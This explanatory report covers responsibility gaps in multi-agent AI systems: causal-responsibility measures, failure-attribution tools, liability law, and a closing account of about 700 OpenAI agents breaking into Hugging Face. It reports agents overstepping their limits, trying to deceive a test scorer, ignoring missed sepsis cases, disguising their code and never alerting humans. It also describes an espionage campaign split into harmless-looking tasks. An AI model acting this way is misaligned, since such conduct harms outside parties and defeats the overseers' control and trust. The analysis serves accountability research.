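The plan for the bank is closer to these cases than to the job queue. Agents wrote it knowing whom it would target, and some saw the ethical problem clearly enough to suggest how to defend the plan. They may not have wanted the borrowers to suffer, but the plan made money by keeping poor people in debt. Some agents in the budget experiment also acted deliberately, stopping other users' jobs without asking. Those runs usually produced more value overall, so the group gained from an act that wronged one of its members.

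The sepsis teams fall somewhere in between. No agent set out to harm patients, but in some runs an agent detected that the program was missing cases and did nothing, or argued that this was acceptable. If the agents were human engineers, someone who did that would be much more to blame than a colleague who never saw the finished program, though the colleague might still be at fault for not looking. Investigators therefore need to find out who on such a team knew of the danger and who could easily have discovered it, since they may find no agent that intended the harm.

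### From simulations to deployed systems

These experiments cannot show how often teams of AI agents cause harm in practice. Shen and colleagues designed their tasks to bring business and ethics into conflict, and most real work involves no such conflict. Srinivasan and colleagues chose tasks on which earlier teams had already done badly. Real companies may also have people check a medical program before anyone uses it, though they may be tempted to leave that job to agents too.

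The size of the gap depends on the setup. For Opus 4.1, the two studies found gaps of about 14 and 15 points on the news task, but on the sepsis task one found 15 points and the other 5. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and every team used a single model. Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more because they will have different histories and developers. That variety should make them less likely to all make the same mistake, but it will not ensure that an agent reads its messages or looks beyond its own part of a task.

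The mechanisms are easier to generalise than the numbers, and two of them have already appeared outside the laboratory. Anthropic based its trial with the three programming languages on behaviour it had seen in real use. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage by splitting its campaign into tasks that looked harmless and giving them to separate agents. The people behind that campaign intended the harm and divided the work to hide it. The consultancy's manager had no such purpose, but dividing the work had a similar effect because the agents working on small parts did not consider what the whole was for.

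Developers could learn more by testing whole teams of agents before they release a model. According to Anderson, their published safety reports contain almost no tests of this kind, perhaps partly because the tests take so much computation. Paliskara and colleagues used about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to run a group of Opus 5 agents once through 74 of their scenarios, and they usually ran each scenario 20 times.

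## Measuring each agent's share in causing a harm

If a team of nine AI agents writes a program that misses sepsis patients, the hospital will want to know which agents caused the failure and how much each contributed. The simplest test is whether the program would have missed the same patients without a given agent's work. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases.

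The but-for test fails when several causes are each enough on their own. In one of Halpern's examples, an arsonist drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes, and either would have burned the forest down. Removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

### Degrees of responsibility

Halpern and Judea Pearl solve this problem by letting other facts vary. If the lightning had not struck, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match is a cause. The same reasoning makes the lightning a cause too. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the idea into a number. An act that is a cause of a harm has a degree of responsibility of

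1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before a change in this act could prevent the harm. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

Suppose 11 people all vote for a proposal. One voter could reverse the result only if five of the others had already switched sides, making the count 6–5. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is instead 6–5, each of the six winners could have reversed it alone, so *k* is 0 and each has degree 1. The five losers have degree 0. But under Naumov and Tao's strict definition, nobody is responsible for either result if the ballot is secret.

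Each of these degrees measures how close an act came to being decisive. One person's degree does not fall just because another person's is high, so the degrees are not shares of a whole. They add up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and to 6 in the close one. The three members of the scooter board each have degree 1, because every test passed by a single vote.

Halpern admits that the definition is naive. Some people may feel that responsibility should fall faster as *k* grows, for example as 1/2*ᵏ*, which would give each voter in the unanimous vote only 1/32. A more serious difficulty is that the degree of responsibility depends on how we describe the situation. Suppose one shareholder has 1,000 votes, another has one, and both support a merger. If shareholders must cast all their votes the same way, the small shareholder has degree 0. If they may split their votes, the small shareholder has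 degree 1/2, because a 500–500 split by the other would have made the single vote decisive. The degree changes even though both shareholders cast the same votes in each case. An investigator would face the same problem when deciding whether an AI agent that edited forty files made one choice or forty.

The description also has to include enough detail. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first and breaks it. Billy's throw would have broken the bottle if she had missed, but it is not a cause because his rock never hit the bottle. A model that includes only who threw, and not whose rock hit, would treat the two throws alike.

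### What a group knew and could have done

Chockler and Halpern account for what an agent knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the agent's average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. For example, in a firing squad of ten, one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The calculation can also use what an agent should have known. A doctor who prescribes a fatal drug without reading about its side effects would then have a high degree of blame.

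A measure based on each agent's expected effect still works badly for groups. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that his own restraint would be useless, and overfishes. The fish die out. Each man was right that he could not have prevented this, so the measure gives him almost no blame.

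Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what the fishermen could have achieved together. For each feasible way of coordinating, they calculate

(fall in the probability of the harm) × (*N* − extra cost)/*N*

and take the highest result as the group's blameworthiness. *N* determines how much of an excuse cost provides. If sensors on the boats would have cut the risk from 95 to 15 per cent, at a cost of a quarter of *N*, the result is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the fishermen had no common language, coordinating might have cost almost *N*, and the group would have had almost no blame.

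Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, which economists developed for dividing the gains from cooperation. Each member's share is the amount by which the group's blameworthiness rises when that member joins, averaged over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

For example, suppose that a manager and two coders could have stopped a dangerous program without any sacrifice, but only if the manager and at least one coder acted together. The three can join a group one at a time in six orders. In four of these orders, the group first becomes able to stop the program when the manager joins. Each coder has that effect in one order. The manager's share is therefore 2/3 and each coder's is 1/6.

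The Shapley value is the only method of assigning shares that meets these three conditions: the shares add up to the group's total, renaming the members does not change their shares, and a member's share does not fall if the amount they add to every subgroup stays the same or rises.

Requiring the shares to add up to the group's total treats blame as a fixed sum, a view that Nozick rejected. If a hundred identical fishermen shared a total of 0.6, each would get 0.006, and if a thousand shared the same total, each would get 0.0006. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that the philosopher David Cooper would probably have rejected this requirement. Cooper compared some group wrongs to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, so that no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it.

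The shares also depend on whose beliefs we use. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a seven-member committee rejects a good bill that needed four votes to pass. Members could have pressured their colleagues, and those who voted no could have voted yes, though this would have disadvantaged them somewhat.

| Member's vote and beliefs | Group's blame | Member's share |
|---|---|---|
| Voted no; others 60% likely to vote yes; changing own vote costs 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
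| Same, but changing own vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Same as first row, but others 40% likely to vote yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Same beliefs as first row, but voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Even the member who voted yes gets a small share, since she could have pressed the others harder. Each row uses a different member's beliefs, so the shares in the last column are not parts of one total. To divide the blame, a judge would have to choose a single set of beliefs, perhaps those of a reasonable committee member.

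The calculation also grows quickly, because *n* agents form 2*ⁿ* subgroups and each needs its own value. Nine agents form 512 subgroups, and fifty form more than a million billion.

### Groups that restrict what others can do

George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, measure how far a group limits someone else's options. They simulate a robot crossing the path of seven pedestrians on a grid. Each can stay put or move one to four squares in any of four directions, which makes 17 options, but some of these would cause a collision. To score a group's effect on one pedestrian, they compare the number of safe options she has with the number she would have had if everyone in the group had stood still. A group that cuts her safe options from eight to six scores (8 − 6)/8, or 0.25.

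One pedestrian in the simulation loses the same two options to both the robot and another pedestrian. If either had stood still, the other would still have blocked those options, so each scores zero alone, although together they remove two options. George and colleagues call this a causal responsibility gap, meaning that a group is causally responsible for something although no member is on its own. This gap concerns only causation, unlike the responsibility gaps that worry philosophers, which concern blame. As in the match and lightning example, it arises because the individual score is a but-for test. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give the robot and the other pedestrian a degree of 1/2 each for the two lost options.

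The gap could still mislead a safety inspector, because the robot restricts three of the seven pedestrians when scored alone but helps to restrict all seven when scored in groups. George and colleagues also rank the agents by influence. They start with agents that restrict someone alone or in the smallest effective group, then add those that matter only in combination with the agents already ranked. This can avoid checking every subgroup, and in the robot example the rankings nearly matched those from Shapley values. In random simulations with eight agents, group effects were most common when agents were close together and crossed aggressively.

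The scores depend on the assumption that everyone should have stood still, which makes a person walking normally look like an obstacle. George and colleagues' method allows other baselines, but whoever chooses one has to decide how the robot and the pedestrians ought to behave.

### Finding the agent and the step

In all these examples, we know what each agent did and what would have happened otherwise. Someone investigating a real team of language-model agents has to work this out from a log that may be very long. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the agent and the step responsible for each. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have led the team to succeed. The best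 method identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time but the right step only 14.2 per cent.

Specialised tools have since done better. *AgenTracer* (2025) introduced a small model trained on real failures, which its developers replayed with corrections to find the decisive step, and on failures they created by planting errors. *AgenTracer* reported that general reasoning models at the time were usually right less than 10 per cent of the time. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the best step-level results of 2026. Its tool gives the log to a language model, records the model's internal activity as it processes each step, and uses a second network to find the step where things went wrong. The table shows how often each method identified the right step on the two parts of Who&When.

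| Method | Automatically designed teams | Hand-designed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

Even the best tool is wrong more than half the time, so nobody should assign blame based on its output alone. It could still save an investigator time. On one part of another benchmark, ReCast ranked the right step first 36 per cent of the time, but in its top five 78 per cent of the time.

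ReCast also scored 91.4 per cent on a newer, easier benchmark, *Who&When Pro*. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) made its 12,326 failures by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then planting one error. Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on part of this benchmark and tested it on the rest, which included many runs by a single agent. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution is already close to perfect on single-agent runs.

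### Failures with several culprits, or none

Low scores on real failures may partly reflect disagreement about the right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently examined 289 logs, and in up to about 60 per cent of cases they disagreed about which step caused the failure. One analyst might fault an agent for not searching the web first, while another thinks it was reasonable to start by writing code. They may agree about everything that happened and differ only over what the agent should have done. The paper argues that several answers can be right at once, even if they name different agents. In the same study, language models run several times on each log found many of the experts' different answers.

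More than one step in a run can also pass the but-for test, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes. Choosing the earliest step gives a benchmark a single answer to score against, but it leaves out later agents that could also have saved the task. The tool in *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) can instead list several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps.

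The choice of definition can change who appears responsible. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. Suppose a coder makes a mistake and a reviewer, who could have caught it, approves the code for release. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the coder appears responsible, because correcting the coder's step would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues' definition points to the reviewer instead, since failure was not inevitable until the reviewer approved the code.

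Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures by customer-service agents and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. By convention, such a failure is labelled at the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end. A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was therefore right 67 to 96 per cent of the time in their data. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method improves on such rules. Several published systems do better than these rules on other data.

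Those agents worked alone, but teams also fail when no agent does a necessary task. If none of the nine agents tests the sepsis program, the log has no entry for the missing test. A tool that chooses among the recorded steps will probably pick the coding agent that wrote the faulty line, even if the lack of testing was the more important failure.

### What the logs must contain

Chen and colleagues' records include, for each step, the step number, the agent's identity, what the agent received and what it produced. The inputs help to show what an agent knew. A log also needs to show when an agent opened a message, because in Paliskara and colleagues' group orders, agents often placed an order before reading a request that had already reached them. To replay a run with one step corrected, investigators need a copy of the files and databases as they were at that step.

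A label such as "coder 3" identifies an agent well enough within one company. If the agents belong to different owners, the label must also be traceable to a person or firm accountable for the agent. The system should record each agent's identity automatically, since agents may misrepresent themselves. In one of Anthropic's trials, agents disguised their own code as a rival's.

A written transcript may not be enough to show that anything went wrong. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, a detector that used the agent's internal activity rated a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one 79 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a detector that used only the text. But a company that rents a closed model from another firm usually cannot record the model's internal activity.

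### From causal shares to blame

Even a perfect log and an agreed measure would not be enough to determine who is to blame. The arsonist and the lightning each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the forest fire, but only the arsonist can be blameworthy. Billy has degree 0 for the broken bottle, although he did the same as Suzy, only more slowly. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, and George and colleagues note that moral responsibility also depends on intention, knowledge and wrongdoing.

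Friedenberg and Halpern's measure comes closer, because it includes what agents believed and what they could have done at a reasonable cost. But it gives a score to anything with beliefs, options and costs, even if it cannot tell right from wrong. A coding agent might therefore score high for the missed sepsis cases and still be no more to blame than the lightning, if it is not a moral agent.

Tracing tools look for the decisive step among those the agents took, so the results might omit people who may be to blame. The log records no step by a hospital director who approved the program without asking for a test, or by an engineer who designed the team with nobody in charge of safety.

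## Where the law places liability

Patients' families can sue a hospital even if it never finds out which of its nine AI agents made the decisive mistake in a sepsis program. Their chances depend on the legal route, because most serious criminal charges against a company require a guilty person inside it, while a claim for compensation may not require anyone to be at fault.

Suppose a clerk at the scooter company certifies to a regulator that the company knows of no fault in its brakes. The clerk believes this, but a complaints officer in the same building has ten reports of frayed brake cables and has never heard of the certificate. It is a crime to make such a statement knowing that it is false. The company has made a false statement, but nobody there has lied. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) uses a similar case to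 explain the limits of American law.

### One guilty person

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for what employees do in the course of their work. If a driver for the scooter company carelessly runs someone over, the company pays, however carefully it chose the driver. American law applies the same principle to crimes. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had paid illegal rebates. The employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. According to Nyquist and colleagues, prosecutors must also prove that at least one employee met every element of the offence, including the guilty state of mind. Neither the clerk nor the complaints officer met every element, so the scooter company is not guilty under this rule.

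English criminal law uses vicarious liability mainly for offences that require no guilty mind. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022) gives the example of a newsagent's owners who were convicted because their assistant sold a lottery ticket to a child while the owners were out. For most other offences, English courts have relied on the identification doctrine, which led to the ferry company's acquittal. Its leading case is *Tesco v Nattrass*, from the early 1970s. A Tesco shop had advertised cheap washing powder when only full-price packs were left, and the store manager hadn't noticed. Tesco had a defence if the mistake was the fault of "another person" and the company itself had taken proper care. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the store manager counted as another person. Only the board, and perhaps a few senior people it had delegated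 its powers to, could be the company's "directing mind and will".

This favours large companies, whose directors rarely deal with customers. When Tesco later faced a charge of selling an age-restricted video to a child, the High Court made an exception and treated the sales assistant's knowledge as Tesco's. Parliament could not have meant, it reasoned, to convict a shopkeeper who works alone and acquit a supermarket. Courts have been less willing to make exceptions for broad offences such as fraud. In 2018, they threw out fraud charges against Barclays, although the people accused of conspiring included its chief executive and its finance chief. The board had not given them full authority over the deals, so even if they were guilty, their guilt was not the bank's. (Four of the accused later stood trial, and all won acquittals.)

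Parliament has since widened the rule. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, a company commits any offence that one of its senior managers commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business or in deciding how to run it. A 2023 act already applied this rule to economic crimes. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists pollution and computer misuse among the offences added in 2026. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability to all offences* (2026) notes that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it tried to prevent the offence.

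Barclays would have found it much harder to get the charges dismissed under this rule, but the scooter company would be no easier to convict. Like the identification doctrine, section 250 requires a guilty individual, though that person can now be less senior. The act may also give companies an incentive to let AI agents run their divisions. It defines a senior manager as an "individual", so if an AI agent runs a division, there may be nobody whose offence the act can attribute to the company.

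### Adding up what employees know

American courts have sometimes treated a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. In 1983 and 1984, James McDonough made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 each at a branch of the Bank of New England, each time using several cheques for less than $10,000. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, but the bank did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew one part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit approved this instruction in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) because large companies divide knowledge among their employees.

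Under this doctrine of collective knowledge, the scooter company knew both what it had certified and that its cables were fraying. This does not establish that the company meant to deceive anyone, because courts have generally refused to infer a guilty intention by combining facts that different employees knew innocently. When the utility Pacific Gas and Electric stood trial in 2016, for example, the judge told the jury that the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had.

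Nyquist and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies, think even the Bank of New England decision seems to depend on one person, a head teller who once chose not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer". But she and another head teller were also tried, for aiding the bank's failure to report, and were acquitted. The First Circuit gave a second basis for the bank's conviction. Staff suspected McDonough was a bookmaker but did not ask whether they had to report him, and the jury could treat this as "flagrant indifference" to the law.

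This kind of indifference is close to what people blame the ferry company for. If the scooter company had issued certificates for years without checking them against its complaints, a prosecutor could make a similar argument. Courts are also reluctant to protect companies that deliberately keep their employees ignorant. However, US Justice Department officials said in December 2025 that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they can also charge an individual. An American company in the scooter company's position would therefore probably escape prosecution.

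### Badly organised companies

A failure-to-prevent offence punishes a company for not stopping somebody else's crime. Under the United Kingdom's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if a person working on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Similar offences cover helping others to evade tax and, since September 2025, fraud, though the fraud offence does not apply to smaller firms, as Buckles' *Significant changes to the corporate "identification doctrine"* notes. Prosecutors do not need a guilty director, but somebody must still have committed the underlying crime. An employee who acted honestly has not committed one, and an AI agent cannot, as the law stands. If a company's agent cheats customers without any person intending it, the company may therefore not be liable, because there may be no underlying crime.

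Corporate manslaughter fits the ferry case much better. Since 2008, a British company has been guilty of this offence if a gross failure in how it manages or organises its activities causes a death, and its senior management played a substantial part in that failure. Peters & Peters' *Hauling companies into the dock* (2022) lists it among the few exceptions to the identification doctrine. No individual has to be guilty. Sheen's finding of sloppiness from top to bottom would have been strong evidence.

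The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant would extend this approach to other offences. According to the Law Commission, she argues that a company's policies and procedures show what it intends, much as using a map shows that someone intends to travel somewhere. If the scooter company's procedure required clerks to certify the brakes without looking at complaints, the company could have a guilty state of mind even though nobody working there had one.

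Convictions of this kind condemn the company itself, which may be the party that deserves the blame if companies can be moral agents. If they cannot, the bereaved get a verdict and see the company pay a fine, but still have no one to blame.

### Liability without fault

Strict liability applies no matter how careful the defendant was. In product liability, a common form of strict liability, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless. The scooter riders could therefore claim compensation for accidents caused by defective cables even if neither the clerk nor the complaints officer had done anything wrong.

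The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies this kind of liability to software. Its recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, name AI systems as an example. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from "after 9 December".

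The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses, so the people the bank's lending program rejected cannot use it. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, manufacturers may escape liability for a defect that appeared only after release, unless it came from something they controlled, such as an update. In most countries they may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This exemption matters for the most difficult kind of responsibility gap, where no test could have revealed that an AI system was dangerous, because it may be that no one is to blame or has to pay.

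The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Rejected loan applicants, for example, must therefore rely on other laws, many of which differ from country to country.

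### California and the autonomous AI defence

In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's legislators, describes the case and says there are no examples of such a defence succeeding.

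In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 added this rule as Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect in January 2026.

A claimant must still prove negligence or another ground for the claim, because the ban does not itself make anyone liable. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so a Californian developer can still use Matthias's argument from unpredictability.

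### One dinner, three companies

Suppose Leila, who is allergic to peanuts, asks an AI assistant to plan and order a dinner. The assistant reports the allergy to a second company's recipe agent, which returns a safe recipe that uses sesame paste. The assistant then sends the shopping list to a third company's shopping agent without mentioning the allergy. Sesame paste is sold out, so the shopping agent orders a similar paste that contains peanuts. Leila trusts the assistant and does not read the label. She is hospitalized, and her losses come to $30,000.

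No person chose this combination of agents. Anita Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that current rules assume a single AI system with an identifiable developer, and so fit such cases badly. Leila has several possible routes:

| Route | Who might be liable | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | An employer whose employee was at fault | No employee did anything wrong, and an AI agent is not an employee |
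| Criminal law | A company with a guilty manager | Nobody committed a crime |
| Negligence | Any company that was careless | Leila may be unable to prove which company's carelessness caused the harm |
| Product liability | The maker of a defective agent | Each agent may work properly when tested alone |

The collective knowledge doctrine would not help either, because it combines what people know within one company, and here no company knew about both the allergy and the peanuts. If one company had run all three agents, it would have known both, provided a court were willing to count what the agents had recorded as the company's knowledge.

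Product liability is more promising. The assistant was arguably defective because it left the allergy out of its order, although its maker could reply that the shopping agent made the dangerous substitution. The maker of a finished product is normally liable for defective parts it builds in. Anita Srinivasan points out that this rule assumes somebody chose the parts in advance, whereas the assistant chose the shopping agent while running. The same problem arises if Leila argues that the assistant's maker authorised what the shopping agent did. A court might well reply that a company that builds an assistant to choose its own helpers is responsible for the assistant's choices. European law would also let the court presume a defect or a causal link if Leila showed that it was likely and that the technology made it excessively difficult to prove.

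In California, AB 316 would prevent the companies from blaming an autonomous AI. Its wording seems to cover all three, though Anita Srinivasan objects that it does not specify which of several companies loses the defence. The bigger problem is that each company can still blame the other two, or blame Leila for not reading the label.

Suppose a court finds the assistant's maker 50 per cent at fault, the recipe company 10 per cent and the shopping company 40 per cent. If each pays only its own share, Leila is owed $15,000, $3,000 and $12,000 respectively, but she loses the $12,000 if the shopping company is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, which the European directive uses, she can collect the full $30,000 from any liable company, and the companies must settle the shares among themselves. Either way, she must first show that at least one of them is liable, which may be impossible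 without a record of the messages the agents exchanged.

Anita Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a log of every handoff between agents and a way to trace each agent to its developer. Legislators should also decide how to divide liability. They could presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. This would suit Leila's case because she dealt only with the assistant, and its maker is in the best position to keep records. But developers might then stop their assistants from using other companies' agents, which would favour firms large enough to build everything themselves.

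If the company had tested its assistant carefully, Leila might receive her $30,000 and have no one to blame. But the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to find out how the assistant loses track of allergies. Liability can therefore help close what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a control gap, even where it compensates for a gap in blame without closing it.

### AI agents that hire people

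*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses AI agents that organise crimes and hire people online to do the physical work. Suppose an agent pays one person to buy fertiliser, another to rent storage space and a third to buy tickets to a football match. Each errand is legal, and all three people may be unaware that they are helping to prepare a terrorist attack.

English law calls a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime an innocent agent, and holds responsible whoever used them. In a sixteenth-century case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not. By the same reasoning, a user who ordered an AI agent to carry out an attack would be guilty. But suppose the user only asked the agent to "make me lots of money", and it set up an illegal pyramid scheme.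 The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the law cannot convict a program. If the agent works through a team of other agents, the crime is even further from what the user or developer had in mind.

Krook examines five scenarios, each with a user, an AI agent, a developer and a hired person, which makes 20 verdicts. By Krook's count, one party is clearly liable, ten might be, depending on what they knew or intended, and nine are not. Five of those nine verdicts are for the AI agent itself, and every scenario has someone who could be liable, because the hired people are liable if they knew enough. The pyramid scheme is one of the more worrying cases because only the hired people could be guilty, and they may know nothing.

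Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired people where a risk is common knowledge, and for developers whose agents endanger society as a whole. One model is the British law on dangerous animals, under which the keeper pays for the harm an animal does. Strict liability is a reasonable way to compensate victims, but it is harder to justify as criminal law, because someone who bought fertiliser for a stranger might go to prison for a plot they had never suspected. Like the person in Elish's moral crumple zone, they would be punished without deserving much of the blame.

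### Whether an AI system should be a legal person

Another proposal is to make AI agents legal persons that could own money, sign contracts and be sued. Supporters point out that companies are legal persons too. Krook describes a proposal by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein to group all of a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Agents can copy themselves, split up and disappear, but the A-corp would remain, and a court could fine it.

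Krook doubts that punishing AI agents themselves would work. If a court bans one instance of a model, the user can start another, and if it bans the whole model, it also punishes instances that did nothing wrong. Even if a court could punish an agent, legal personhood would not make the agent blameworthy, since a shell company is a legal person whether or not it can tell right from wrong.

Critics also fear that legal personhood would protect owners. Michael Duffy, a legal scholar quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, warns that companies could profit from AI systems and then avoid liability for the harm those systems do. If Air Canada's chatbot had been a separate legal person, Moffatt might have had to sue a defendant with no money.

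The corporate precedent partly supports both sides. Companies can own property and pay damages, but they protect their shareholders, who usually lose no more than they invested. If Leila's assistant were an A-corp with $2,000 in the bank, she might recover only $2,000 of her $30,000 unless she could also sue its maker. Compulsory insurance, which List's licensing proposal allows for, could cover the rest, but the maker could buy the same insurance without creating a new legal person. Personhood would be most useful for agents with no traceable owner, but somebody would have to register and fund an A-corp for them, and people who want to stay anonymous are unlikely to do that.

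## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents owned by OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written and done. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on the same day that OpenAI published its own account.

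### From a failed test to an attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve secret data. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

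On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a place where other agents could read its messages and asked for help. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours of the first request, they had worked out the secret data without using the flaws. But they had read about the test online and believed a scorer would check how they had got their answers, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. Some thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how the scorer worked. On 11 July they broke in, and over the next two days they ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied private code. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

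Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI says its security staff noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

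### What the agents knew and wanted

Different agents took the lead at different times. The agent that first asked for help also started the search for a way into Hugging Face. It gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. This second agent became the main organiser of the work on the scorer and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Two others did much of the coordination after the attack began. One of them had no clear plan for using what it might find, but reasoned that it had budget to spare and could help the others.

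Most of the rest joined within hours. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
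| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Few of the agents, then, joined only because others had asked, but their peers made it easier to set doubts aside. One agent acknowledged that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. OpenAI describes another that paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. When a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent took this as authorisation.

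Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, and some called it unethical. No human intended this harm, but many agents intended to break in. Wijk and colleagues checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for whether agents recognised that they were doing wrong, so the number that did is less certain.

Such doubts seldom changed what an agent did. A few agents refused to take part, and one carried on but avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. The first agent dropped the idea, but the attack on the company that hosted the data continued. A scan of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one. Some reasoned that it was not their task, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one.

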